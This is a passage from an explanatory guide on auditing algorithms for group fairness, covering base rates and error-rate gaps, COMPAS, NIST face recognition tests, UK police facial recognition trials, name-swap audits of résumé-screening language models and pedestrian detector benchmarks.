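Covariate shift occurs if, for example, one group of patients is older but a 70-year-old has the same risk in either group. Outcome shift occurs if something unrecorded, such as damp housing, makes patients in one group more likely to fall ill than patients with identical records in the other. Label shift occurs if a disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both. Presentation shift occurs if the disease is equally common in both groups but its rash looks different on dark skin. When these differences are combined, the same guarantees hold as for outcome shift.

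Label shift is the only setting that guarantees equal error rates, and only if the model doesn't use the patient's group as an input. Suppose a blood test finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people in every group. A positive result is right 80% of the time in a group where 20% of people have the disease, and 94% of the time where 50% do. If the developer adds group membership to the model so that scores reflect those different risks, the error rates will differ between groups. An auditor who compared only error rates would conclude that the model had become less fair, even though it had become more accurate.

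Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data, training models on 50,000 people and testing them on 20,000 in each setting. As the theory implies, adding group membership generally improved predictions in every setting except covariate shift. It also calibrated the scores for both groups, but it often lowered one error rate while raising the other. Adding group membership made little difference when the other features already predicted it almost perfectly.

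A further experiment used US census data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance, comparing racial and ethnic groups. For income, group membership improved predictions only slightly, and differences in features such as education and occupation explained much of the variation in performance. For insurance, group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, and features explained much less of the variation. The same audit result therefore needed different explanations in two tasks built from the same survey. However, the true causal structure of the census data is unknown, so the experiment can't confirm these explanations.

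One practical check is to see whether a simple modeling change improves predictions for a group. If it does, the original model can't have been the best available, whatever the base rates were. For example, the census income model's scores were poorly calibrated for a small combined group of 8,910 people, including Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Adding group membership as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did.

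### When equal performance is misleading

The absence of gaps is not reliable evidence of fairness either. Besides the degraded COMPAS scores, Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of police who begin arresting many Black people for minor drug offences. If these people pose little risk of violence and courts release them before trial, their releases count as correct decisions. This lowers the false alarm rate for Black defendants, even though the new policy has arguably harmed Black people.

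Selection bias can mislead an auditor more thoroughly because it affects who appears in the data. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, non-cases had an 80% chance of entering the dataset in both groups, while cases had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. A model that fitted those data perfectly would give someone with a true risk of 50% a score of about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. If the auditor tested the model on data collected in the same way, its scores would look perfectly calibrated for both groups.

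The error that selection introduces depends on what determines who enters the dataset. If entry depends only on recorded features or group membership, the best predictor that uses both stays calibrated in the full population. If entry depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but a given score still means the same risk in both groups. If entry depends on the outcome together with group or features, the same score can mean different risks in the two groups. The auditor can't tell from the test data which case applies and has to find out how people came to be included.

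### Comparing groups after matching

If groups differ in age or severity of illness, an auditor may want to compare their performance as though they didn't. Pfohl and colleagues do this with weighted evaluation. The auditor chooses a variable V, such as age, and weights everyone in the test data so that the distribution of V matches that of group a. The weights are proportional to P(A = a | V), the chance that a person with that value of V belongs to the group. The auditor then subtracts the weighted result for the whole population, M_a, from the group's own result:

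T_a = (average performance in group a) − M_a

Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients in both groups. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B are under 65, the overall error rates are 8% and 14%. When the whole population is reweighted to match group B's mix of ages, its error rate is also 14%, so T_B is zero and age accounts for the difference between the groups.

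The choice of V determines what the comparison tests. Matching on the score tests whether the same score means the same risk in each group. In the simulations, matching on the features removed the gap under covariate shift or when the features nearly revealed the group. Matching on the outcome removed it only under label shift, and only for models that didn't use group membership.

Accounting for a gap does not justify it. The 20% error rate for older patients might reflect how hard their illnesses are to predict, or the developer might have trained the model on too few of them. T_B is zero in either case. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, under covariate shift, a badly fitted model that ignores group membership passes the matched test just as the best one does.

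A more serious problem arises when the matching variable is itself a product of discrimination. Jung and colleagues discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a US Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded most Black employees and had little to do with performing the job. Comparing only workers with the same education would have shrunk the racial gap in promotions, because the diploma rule was the means of exclusion. Similarly, matching mortgage applicants by neighbourhood would have failed to detect redlining, the practice of refusing loans to minority neighbourhoods.

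Their alternative is to estimate each person's risk from all the recorded information, then compare people matched on that estimate alone. Neighbourhood or education then counts only as far as it predicts the outcome. They applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. The difference was substantially larger than in a conventional analysis that controlled for everything on record. The method still depends on a trustworthy measure of the outcome, and officers may have acted on things they never wrote down. The result persisted, however, when the researchers allowed for fairly large omissions.

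The choice of controls matters for COMPAS too. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, the ratio was 1.72. Which number is better depends partly on whether a criminal record reflects how someone behaved or how heavily the police patrolled their street. An auditor should publish both numbers and justify the choice of controls.

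### What a gap proves

Suppose an auditor establishes that unequal base rates account for a gap and that no available model would do better. Some people would still object to the gap, and they have a good argument. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, the average difference in sentence between two groups of people who would never reoffend is

(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (difference in false alarm rates)

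If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false alarm rate is 20% in one group and 5% in another, then people in the first group who would not reoffend serve 1.8 months more on average than such people in the second. Different base rates explain this gap, but the people serving the extra months did nothing to raise their group's base rate.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that equalising the rates means holding people with the same risk to different standards, or using worse predictions, and that either can harm both groups. This is convincing if an error does about the same harm whoever it affects. They concede that different thresholds could be justified if detaining Black defendants did more social damage than detaining white ones. But that justification would depend on the harm detention does, and the right thresholds would not necessarily equalise the error rates.

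Defenders of calibration argue that a given score should correspond to the same risk in every group. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, decision-makers have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to group. COMPAS is not calibrated by sex. In Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who relied on the scores without considering sex would therefore have been too harsh on women.

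But calibration is easy to satisfy, even with an unfair score. A bank could score applicants only by postcode, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area defaulted equally often, the scores could be calibrated, but the bank could still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who lived in poorer areas. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, writes that ordinary machine learning often produces calibrated scores without anyone aiming for them, which has led some researchers to doubt that checking calibration detects much bias.

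A lack of calibration doesn't always seem unfair either. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people don't consider it unfair in ordinary hiring and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Fleisher imagines a city that gives every house the top risk score for lead paint because missing a house with lead could poison a child. The same score corresponds to a higher actual risk for Black homeowners, whose houses more often contain lead, but nobody has grounds for complaint.

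Viganò and colleagues object to the coin example because a coin's label gives that coin's own chances, whereas most software assesses a person using data about other people. Equal error rates might therefore still be necessary for such software to be fair. Fleisher answers that the predictions would still be fair if each coin were labelled from the past behaviour of coins made in the same batch. That seems right, but the rooms still aren't much like racial groups because, as Hedden acknowledges, rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence which coins people hold.

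In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness treat bias as a departure from what would maximise the decision-maker's profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. A developer can only forecast those effects before release, so his argument is a reason to keep measuring after release, in addition to comparing errors beforehand.

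Fleisher treats a gap as evidence of unfairness that other facts can strengthen or defeat, which is the most useful position for an auditor. Hellman (2020) takes a similar view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives gives important reasons to suspect unfairness but does not amount to it.

In the earlier hospital example, the gap in missed cases is strong evidence of a flaw in the model. Both groups had the same base rate, so base rates can't explain why the model missed three times as many cases in group B. The model also understated the risk for some group B patients, an error that recalibrating the scores could reduce. If the scores had been accurate and the condition rarer in group B, the same gap would have been much weaker evidence of a flaw, but the hospital would still have had to decide what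 to do about the patients it was missing.

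## Ways of designing an audit

The hospital in the earlier example tested its model on past patients' records, so the auditors already knew who had needed care. This is one of five common audit designs, which differ in where the test cases come from and how the auditor knows the right answer.

| Design | Source of the test cases | How the auditor knows the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled benchmark | A fixed dataset, often public | Labels that come with the dataset |
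| Independent test on unseen data | A collection that the tester keeps private | The tester's own records |
| Replay of past cases | Stored inputs from earlier work | What happened afterwards |
| Matched inputs | Copies of one input that differ only in a group cue | The copies should get the same result |
| Simulation or staged trial | Invented cases, or volunteers in a realistic setting | The tester set up the cases |

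### Scoring a labelled benchmark

In a benchmark test, the auditor takes a dataset in which every item has a group label and an outcome label, runs the system on every item, applies the decision threshold and compares error rates between groups. *Gender Shades* used this design, as do studies that run pedestrian detectors on labelled road scenes. The test is cheap, and anyone with the dataset can repeat it on the next version or on a rival product.

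A benchmark can reveal gaps only on inputs like the ones it contains, and including the same number of inputs from each group does not make them comparable in other ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the example of BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset with equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces. Researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the images. If a system did better on those faces, an auditor could not tell whether ethnicity or size was the reason. A developer may also have trained the system on a public benchmark, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

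An audit's results depend on the system's settings as well as the test data. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of the US Congress with mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members, disproportionately people of color. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, when the documentation recommended 99% for police work, and that the mix of people in the mugshots could have produced the disparity. The ACLU replied that a product with an inaccurate default setting was dangerous. Both had a point, since the test showed how the software performed for a customer who kept the default, but not for a police force that followed the documentation.

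### Independent tests on unseen data

NIST, the US standards institute, keeps its test photographs private, which prevents algorithms from memorising them. Developers submit their face-recognition algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same images. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US arrests, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the arrest photographs were labelled by race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a rough proxy and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

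An audit of a biometric matching system can apply the same match threshold to every group, as most real systems do. Many academic studies instead report each group's miss rate at the same false match rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. Suppose a system with a single threshold wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000 in one group and one in 100 in another. A researcher who raises the second group's threshold until its rate is also one in 10,000 will find no gap in false matches and will report more misses for that group than the system would produce in use.

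False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration-application photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. On US arrest photographs, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Women had more false matches than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

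The pattern of misses depended on the photographs. Algorithms missed Asian and American Indian people most often on the well-lit arrest photographs, but generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often on the lower-quality border photographs. Several highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches, so a large gap was avoidable even in 2019.

NIST has continued the tests. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* summarises results for algorithms that compare two photographs, in a table last updated in March 2025. It covers false matches in 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. The table includes several summary measures, which can give very different impressions. Suppose the false match rates in four groups are 1, 10, 10 and 100 per million:

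- The worst rate divided by the best is 100.
- The worst rate divided by the ordinary average (30.25) is 3.3.
- The worst rate divided by the geometric mean, which here is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together (10), is 10.

If the best group's rate fell from 1 to 0.1, the worst-to-best ratio would rise from 100 to 1,000, although nobody would be worse off. The ratio of the worst group's rate to the ordinary average would hardly change. NIST also reports the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality based on the differences between all the groups.

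According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best-performing algorithm's false match rate in March 2025 was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 (about one in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about one in 15,000). Across the ten best performers, the average false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. Over successive versions, the gaps had shrunk for some developers and grown for others.

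The 358 is probably the least reliable of these figures because it compares the two most extreme of many small groups, and a ratio of two noisy estimates is noisier than either. Wrong labels could also inflate it. If a government file lists the same person under two names, a correct match counts as a false one, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5, but he has an interest in a low number, and the federation's only cited source is a personal communication.

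Participation in NIST's test is voluntary, so a developer can avoid it. NIST says it tests algorithms, not the finished products that contain them.

### When a ratio of 100 matters

As the earlier example of rare misses showed, a large ratio can describe a tiny difference. In face recognition, the size of the difference depends on how many faces the software compares. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons in group A and once in 10,000 in group B. For unlocking a phone, both rates are small, and an error requires a stranger to try the phone in the first place. But a police search compares one face with many others. If each comparison has a false match rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N people is

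1 − (1 − f)^N

The table assumes that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person searched for.

| People in the database | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.01 points |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 64 | 62 points |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 100% | 1.6 | 37 points |

The 100-fold gap hardly matters in the first row, but in the third row, most searches for someone in group B would return an innocent person. Some search algorithms do more than compare faces one pair at a time, and NIST says those need separate tests.

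The National Physical Laboratory's figures for the Cognitec software show a 100-fold gap at a threshold of 0.80, where the false match rate was 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for White faces. A parliamentary committee repeated this comparison in a letter published by the UK Parliament. In 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, those rates would produce 40 wrong results for Asian faces and fewer than one for White faces. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio was below 4, but the rates rose to 43.7% and 11.6%. The lower threshold would therefore bring many more innocent people from both groups to investigators' attention, despite its smaller ratio.

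The absolute rates therefore matter most in deciding whether to use a system, because they determine how many people it will harm. The ratio is more useful for diagnosis, since a large one suggests that the developer should look for a cause, such as too few training photographs of one group. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a high ratio in good conditions may predict an equally high or higher one in bad conditions, where errors are common. Some evidence supports this, but researchers lack large collections of poor-quality photographs with known identities, and the federation considers the question hard to settle.

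### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the auditor runs the system on stored inputs from earlier work, without letting anyone act on the output, and compares the results with what is now known. The inputs are realistic, and the test puts nobody at risk. The main weakness is the outcome labels. An old police investigation may record a conviction, but if the police never identified the person on the CCTV, the auditor has no correct answer to compare with the system's output. Cases with known answers are probably easier than the rest. A replay also can't show how people would have behaved differently if the system had been in use.

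The police partly solved the labelling problem by placing volunteers in the crowd before making the recording. In 2022, the 401 volunteers from the Cognitec test also walked past live face-recognition cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge, so the testers knew which volunteers had passed and when. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers replayed this footage through software that was not used at the original event. They used a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, first with the volunteers on it and then without them.

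| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts, everyone | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, White people | Volunteers with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0.12% | 27 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0.00% | 10 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0.00% | 3 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 1 |

Police watchlists are much smaller, so the National Physical Laboratory estimated the false alert rate for a watchlist of 18,000 photographs by dividing these figures by ten. Police guidance suggests a limit of one false alert per 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women was 2.7 per 1,000, and the laboratory judged the system inequitable. At 55, the laboratory judged the system equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

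The evidence for the verdict at 55 is weak because only three volunteers had false alerts. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the seven alerts, in about half of her ten walks. If the software confuses her with someone on the list, it will keep doing so, but one person can't show how often this happens to Black women in general. Dividing the observed rate by ten gives 0.8 alerts per 1,000, just inside the limit. The result is compatible both with no gap and with a gap large enough to break the limit.

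In a replay, differences between recording days can also look like differences between groups. The software recognised 93% of volunteers at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July but 84% on Oxford Street on 7 July. More Black volunteers attended on 28 July than on the other dates, which contributed to their higher recognition rate. Spreading each group evenly over the recording days would have prevented this.

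### Changing only a group cue

In a matched-input test, the auditor copies an input, changes only a sign of group membership, and compares the system's outputs for the two versions to check whether it would have treated the same person differently. The design suits hiring, where good outcome labels are scarce, because the auditor doesn't need to know which applicant would have done the job best.

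In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) audited language models that rank résumés by varying the applicants' names. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added first names typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men to each résumé, using 20 names for each group and always the surname Williams. Three models (E5-Mistral-7b-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral) converted every résumé and job description into a list of numbers so that a computer could measure how similar two texts were. They used ten versions of the instructions. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description and tested whether some groups' names appeared among them significantly more often than others.

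Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% of the tests, women's names in 11.1%, and neither in 37%. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These race figures can't be shares of 27 tests, since one test is 3.7%, and the article doesn't explain the discrepancy. Black men's names never had the advantage over white men's names. They had the advantage over Black women's names in 14.8% of tests, and Black women's names had it over them in about two-thirds.

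These percentages are the share of tests in which a difference was statistically significant, and with this many résumés even a small difference can be significant. A result of 85% is strong evidence that the models consistently favoured white-associated names, but it doesn't measure how much an applicant's first name changes their chance of an interview. Measuring that requires each group's selection rate.

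The study also shows that changing a name can change more than perceived race. To reflect US population sizes, Wilson and Caliskan chose white-associated names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. Language models learn from text, so they may handle common and rare names differently, whatever race the names suggest. The gap between Black and white names could therefore come from race, rarity or both. Rarity is a poor explanation for the gap between Black men's and Black women's names, because those two sets were about equally frequent.

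This result is enough for an employer who wants to know whether the software disadvantages applicants with these names, because the applicants are no better off if rarity is the reason. A developer trying to fix the model needs to know whether rarity is the cause, and could test this by comparing Black-associated names with white-associated names of the same frequency, and rare white-associated names with common ones. First names can also suggest age, class or religion, so an auditor should use many names for each group and check whether a few of them produce most of the effect. The 20 Black men's names were the most distinctive in the researchers' source, and many Black men have names that would give a model a much weaker signal of race.

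A test that changes only the name on a résumé can miss discrimination based on the rest of it. Wilson and Caliskan mention an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down graduates of women's colleges. Changing the name would leave the college in place, so the tool would mark down both versions equally.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, extends the idea to several cues at once. The auditor lists the features that reveal group membership, sets them all to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the person again:

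shift = original score − score with the group cues replaced

If the pass mark is 60, an applicant who scores 58 after a shift of −5 would have scored 63 without it and passed. Another who scores 30 after a shift of −20 would still have failed, with 50. The method flags the first applicant for review, although the second lost more points. Barach tested it on census and criminal-justice records, not on résumés. Reviewing 5% of the decisions found 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. But the paper defines a harmed person as someone whose result changes in the same calculation, so the figures show that the method sorts cases efficiently but are not evidence that its definition of harm is right. The test also misses any cue that is not on the auditor's list.

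Matched inputs, like selection rates, can't show whether a system's decisions are correct. Invented applications also can't show how the groups fare in a real pool of applicants. Measuring that requires records of actual decisions, such as those for the four million job applications covered in the next part, on hiring.

### Why the employer has to test as well

The résumé results suggest that an employer who builds a screening tool on a general-purpose language model can't rely on the model developer's own tests. Which sex had the advantage varied across the 27 combinations of model and occupation, so a school hiring teachers could not learn what to expect from an average over all of them. The employer also writes the instructions, decides how many applicants go through and chooses which documents the model reads, and the developer usually can't see these choices.

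Companies that sell finished hiring systems know more about how the systems will be used, but their claims are hard to check. Wilson and Caliskan cite a study of these companies' public statements, which found that many said they reduced bias but gave little evidence of how. Wilson and Caliskan themselves used openly available models because outsiders rarely get access to commercial systems. Grother and colleagues similarly concluded that owners of face recognition systems have to know their algorithm, and will usually learn more by measuring it on their own images than from published results.

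### Simulations and staged trials

Simulation lets an auditor create cases that are rare or dangerous in reality and change one condition at a time. They could generate thousands of patients with an uncommon disease, or put the same virtual pedestrian on a road by day and by night. But the results depend on the simulation's assumptions. If the designer doesn't know that a rash looks different on dark skin, the simulated patients won't have that difference, and the audit will miss any performance gap it causes.

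A staged trial uses real equipment and real people in prepared situations. Its main advantage over live monitoring is that testers can count misses, because they know exactly who was present. When police cameras scan a street, an officer can find out that an alert was wrong, but nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed.

Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a trial in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police camera vans in Chelmsford. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the vans' Corsight system recognised only 50.7% of the actors on the watchlist at the threshold of 55 that the force was using. In the laboratory's replay, Corsight's software recognised 89% at the same threshold.

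The two tests used different cameras, streets and people, and any of these could account for the difference. The laboratory's footage came from bright, sunny days, and its volunteers, unlike people on an ordinary high street, were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. For Essex, the staged trial is probably the better guide to how many wanted people the system will miss, because it used the force's own vans.

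In both tests, the system recognised Black men most often, though only the Cambridge researchers found the difference statistically significant. Essex Police stopped using the cameras while it waited for the laboratory's report, took advice and then kept the threshold at 55. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is true of the laboratory's results at 55, which included hardly any false alerts to compare. At 50 and below, the laboratory found a statistically significant gap, and Black women had the highest rate of false identification.

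A trial is no longer staged if it can affect people who never agreed to take part. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* discusses ten "operational" trials that London's Metropolitan Police ran between 2016 and 2019, in which officers looked for people who were actually wanted. The university's researchers question whether these were trials at all. The trials could lead to stops and arrests, so they were deployments by the definition used here.

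### A fixed version and a written plan

In any design, the auditor has to test the version people will use, with the same settings. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, found that Essex Police had justified its threshold with a figure from the laboratory's earlier test of software from another company, NEC. Biometric Update reports that, on that basis, the force committed in its assessment to a setting of "0.6 or above". A score of 0.6 from one product has no fixed relation to a score of 0.6 from another, so the test gave no evidence about the force's own system.

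Corsight told the force that it had improved its algorithm after the Cambridge study. If the force installs the improved version, it will need a new test, as with Cognitec's later versions. For a language model, the instructions have to stay fixed along with the model, because rewording them can change the ranking.

Auditors should also write down the groups, metrics, threshold, exclusions and rule for acting on the result before seeing any data. Otherwise they may choose the comparison that looks best or worst. The National Physical Laboratory fixed its standard for statistical significance in advance, but it chose the thresholds for its detailed Cognitec analysis partly because differences between groups were visible there. It disclosed this, and the choice made gaps easier to find. A vendor with the same freedom could have chosen a threshold of 0.90, where there were no false matches,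 and reported only that result.

### Test cases that match the place of use

Like the Cognitec test, benchmarks tend to use clearer photographs than the police often have, and written evidence to the UK Parliament calls their quality unrealistically good. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the algorithm that performed best on arrest photographs missed about one true match in 500, but missed about one in 30 when it compared visa photographs with pictures taken at a kiosk. Even a kiosk is an easier setting than a dark street.

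The mix of people in a test also affects each group's share of the errors. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who the Cognitec software, at a threshold of 0.70, would wrongly return as its top match in searches for people not in the database. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of those returned were Black women and 4% were White men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, 9% were Black women and 29% were White men. The software's error rates were the same in both calculations. A balanced test is the right way to compare error rates because it includes enough people from each group, but estimating who will bear the errors requires the real mix of searches.

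### The auditor's access and independence

An auditor's findings depend on how much access the system's owner gives. An auditor who sees only the final decisions can measure error rates at one threshold, but one who also has the scores can calculate them at every threshold. The National Physical Laboratory did this by running Corsight's software at a very low threshold and applying stricter ones afterwards. To learn why error rates differ between groups, an auditor usually also needs the training data or permission to retrain the model.

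Even if an independent body runs the test, a supplier can influence a buyer by choosing which results to send. Essex Police (2026) lists US government test results among its evidence on equality and notes that the supplier provided them during procurement. Those results may be accurate, but a buyer can't tell from them whether less favourable ones exist.

The customer can also control when the findings come out. The Home Office commissioned the Cognitec test from an independent laboratory. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and the final report was ready in April 2025. The public saw it that December. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the data regulator learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular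 contact with the Home Office and the police. For at least a year, people outside government who could have acted on the findings didn't have them. An audit contract can prevent this by setting a publication date before testing begins.

### Testing people and software together

The Home Office says that trained operators, not the algorithm, will make the decisions in its new face-matching service. Human review could reduce the harm from a gap in error rates between groups, but it could also widen the gap. Suppose the software returns a wrong person in 40 of every 1,000 searches for one group and 4 of every 1,000 for another. If operators reject 90% of the wrong results in both groups, 4 and 0.4 per 1,000 searches remain, so the difference shrinks but the ratio stays at 10. If they reject only 70% in the first group and still 90% in the second, 12 and 0.4 remain, and the ratio rises to 30.

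Human review is likely to be weak. According to the evidence to the UK Parliament, most people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces and underestimate how hard it is. The Federation of American Scientists points out that software often outperforms people and makes its mistakes on the hardest cases, where a human check is least likely to help. The Federation also describes how US police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for a crime he did not commit.

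Investigators can set a face search's threshold to zero and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces. Grother and colleagues note that every search for someone who isn't in the database then returns wrong people, so the false match rate is 100% for every group. In these searches, the rate can't be used to predict differences in who gets accused, which will depend on how the reviewers choose among the 50.

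A joint test would give trained operators cases with known answers, including many in which the right person is absent, and count their final decisions by demographic group. Half the operators could work with the software and half without it, to measure the software's effect. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020) published a plan for a similar test in which officers would use a face-recognition tool on CCTV from past investigations. Until then, the tool's developers had tested it only in a laboratory, with actors and mock scenarios. Officers in such a test know that nobody will be arrested, so they may be more or less careful than they would be with a real suspect and a deadline.

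## Tests of pedestrian detection for automated vehicles

A pedestrian detector takes an image from a vehicle's camera and draws a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers usually test detectors on benchmarks of street photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian and recorded each one's apparent age, sex or skin tone. They then compare the detector's boxes with the annotators' boxes.

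### How testers count a miss

The comparison uses a measure of overlap called intersection over union:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Most tests count a person as detected if the detector's box overlaps the box marked around that person by at least 50%, and as missed otherwise. These audits mostly compare miss rates, because a false alarm (a box that matches nobody) can't be assigned to a demographic group.

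The overlap rule is stricter for people who appear small in the image. Suppose a marked box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 4,000 of the 6,000 pixels they cover together, so the overlap is 67%, which passes a 50% threshold but would fail a 75% one. For someone half as wide and half as tall, the same 10-pixel error leaves an overlap of only 43%, and the tester records a miss even at the 50% threshold.

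Testers also discard boxes below a confidence threshold. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured the effect of this threshold with eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The table shows the overall miss rates of three of the detectors. The last column shows how many more people F2DNet missed when they were side-on to the car than when they had their backs to it.

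| Confidence threshold | Cascade R-CNN | F2DNet | YOLOv12-S | F2DNet's gap, side view against back view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 2.2 points |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 11.4% | 19.8% | 4.8 points |
| 0.50 | 8.1% | 20.1% | 31.3% | 6.2 points |
| 0.75 | 10.8% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 7.7 points |

At a threshold of zero, the detector keeps every detection, so it misses few people but would make a car brake for many pedestrians who aren't there. Nobody can tell which row applies to a vehicle without knowing the threshold it uses.

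Most tests leave out pedestrians who appear very small in the image, and the cut-off can affect groups differently. If a 1.7-metre adult standing 20 metres from the camera is 100 pixels tall in the image, a 1.1-metre child at the same distance is about 65 pixels tall. A test with an 80-pixel minimum would include the adult and leave out the child.

### Skin tone and loosely fitting boxes

In a 2019 study, Wilson and colleagues used driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They divided pedestrians into lighter and darker skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to predict how easily skin burns. The main test set had 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. The researchers ran eight versions of two general object detectors and reported average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both misses and false alarms across confidence thresholds.

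With the usual requirement that a detector's box overlap the labelled box by at least 50%, the average scores were 92.0 for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 for darker-skinned people. With a 75% requirement, they were 67.1 and 55.9. The detectors therefore found the two groups about equally well, but their boxes fitted darker-skinned people less closely. A poorly fitting box is a different failure from a missed detection, but it could matter if the car uses the box to work out where someone is standing.

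Part of the gap may come from how annotators drew the boxes. In these driving images, a person's box often includes their umbrella or suitcase, but in the everyday photographs used to train the eight detectors it generally doesn't. If a suitcase makes the marked box 80 pixels wide and the detector draws a 50-pixel-wide box of the same height around the person alone, the overlap is 63%, below the 75% that the stricter rule requires. When the researchers retrained one detector on the driving images, its gap at 75% overlap fell from 9.5 to 6.3 points, so the difference in how boxes were drawn is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

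Chance could explain the difference in detection scores between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their scores for darker-skinned people were accurate only to within 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They found the same pattern in their larger training set and across many models, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. However, the models were tested on the same 100 people, so an unrepresentative sample could skew all their results in the same direction.

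The evidence for other explanations was weaker. Removing partly hidden people widened the average gap at 75% overlap from 11.2 to 12.5 points. The one detector tested at night did better on darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 darker-skinned people in that test. One detector had a 2.8-point gap across all lighting conditions, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues later miscited as 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light.

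The training images had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. Giving errors on darker-skinned people three times the weight in training raised the score at 75% overlap from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. Because both scores rose, the gap shrank by only about a point.

### Children and adults

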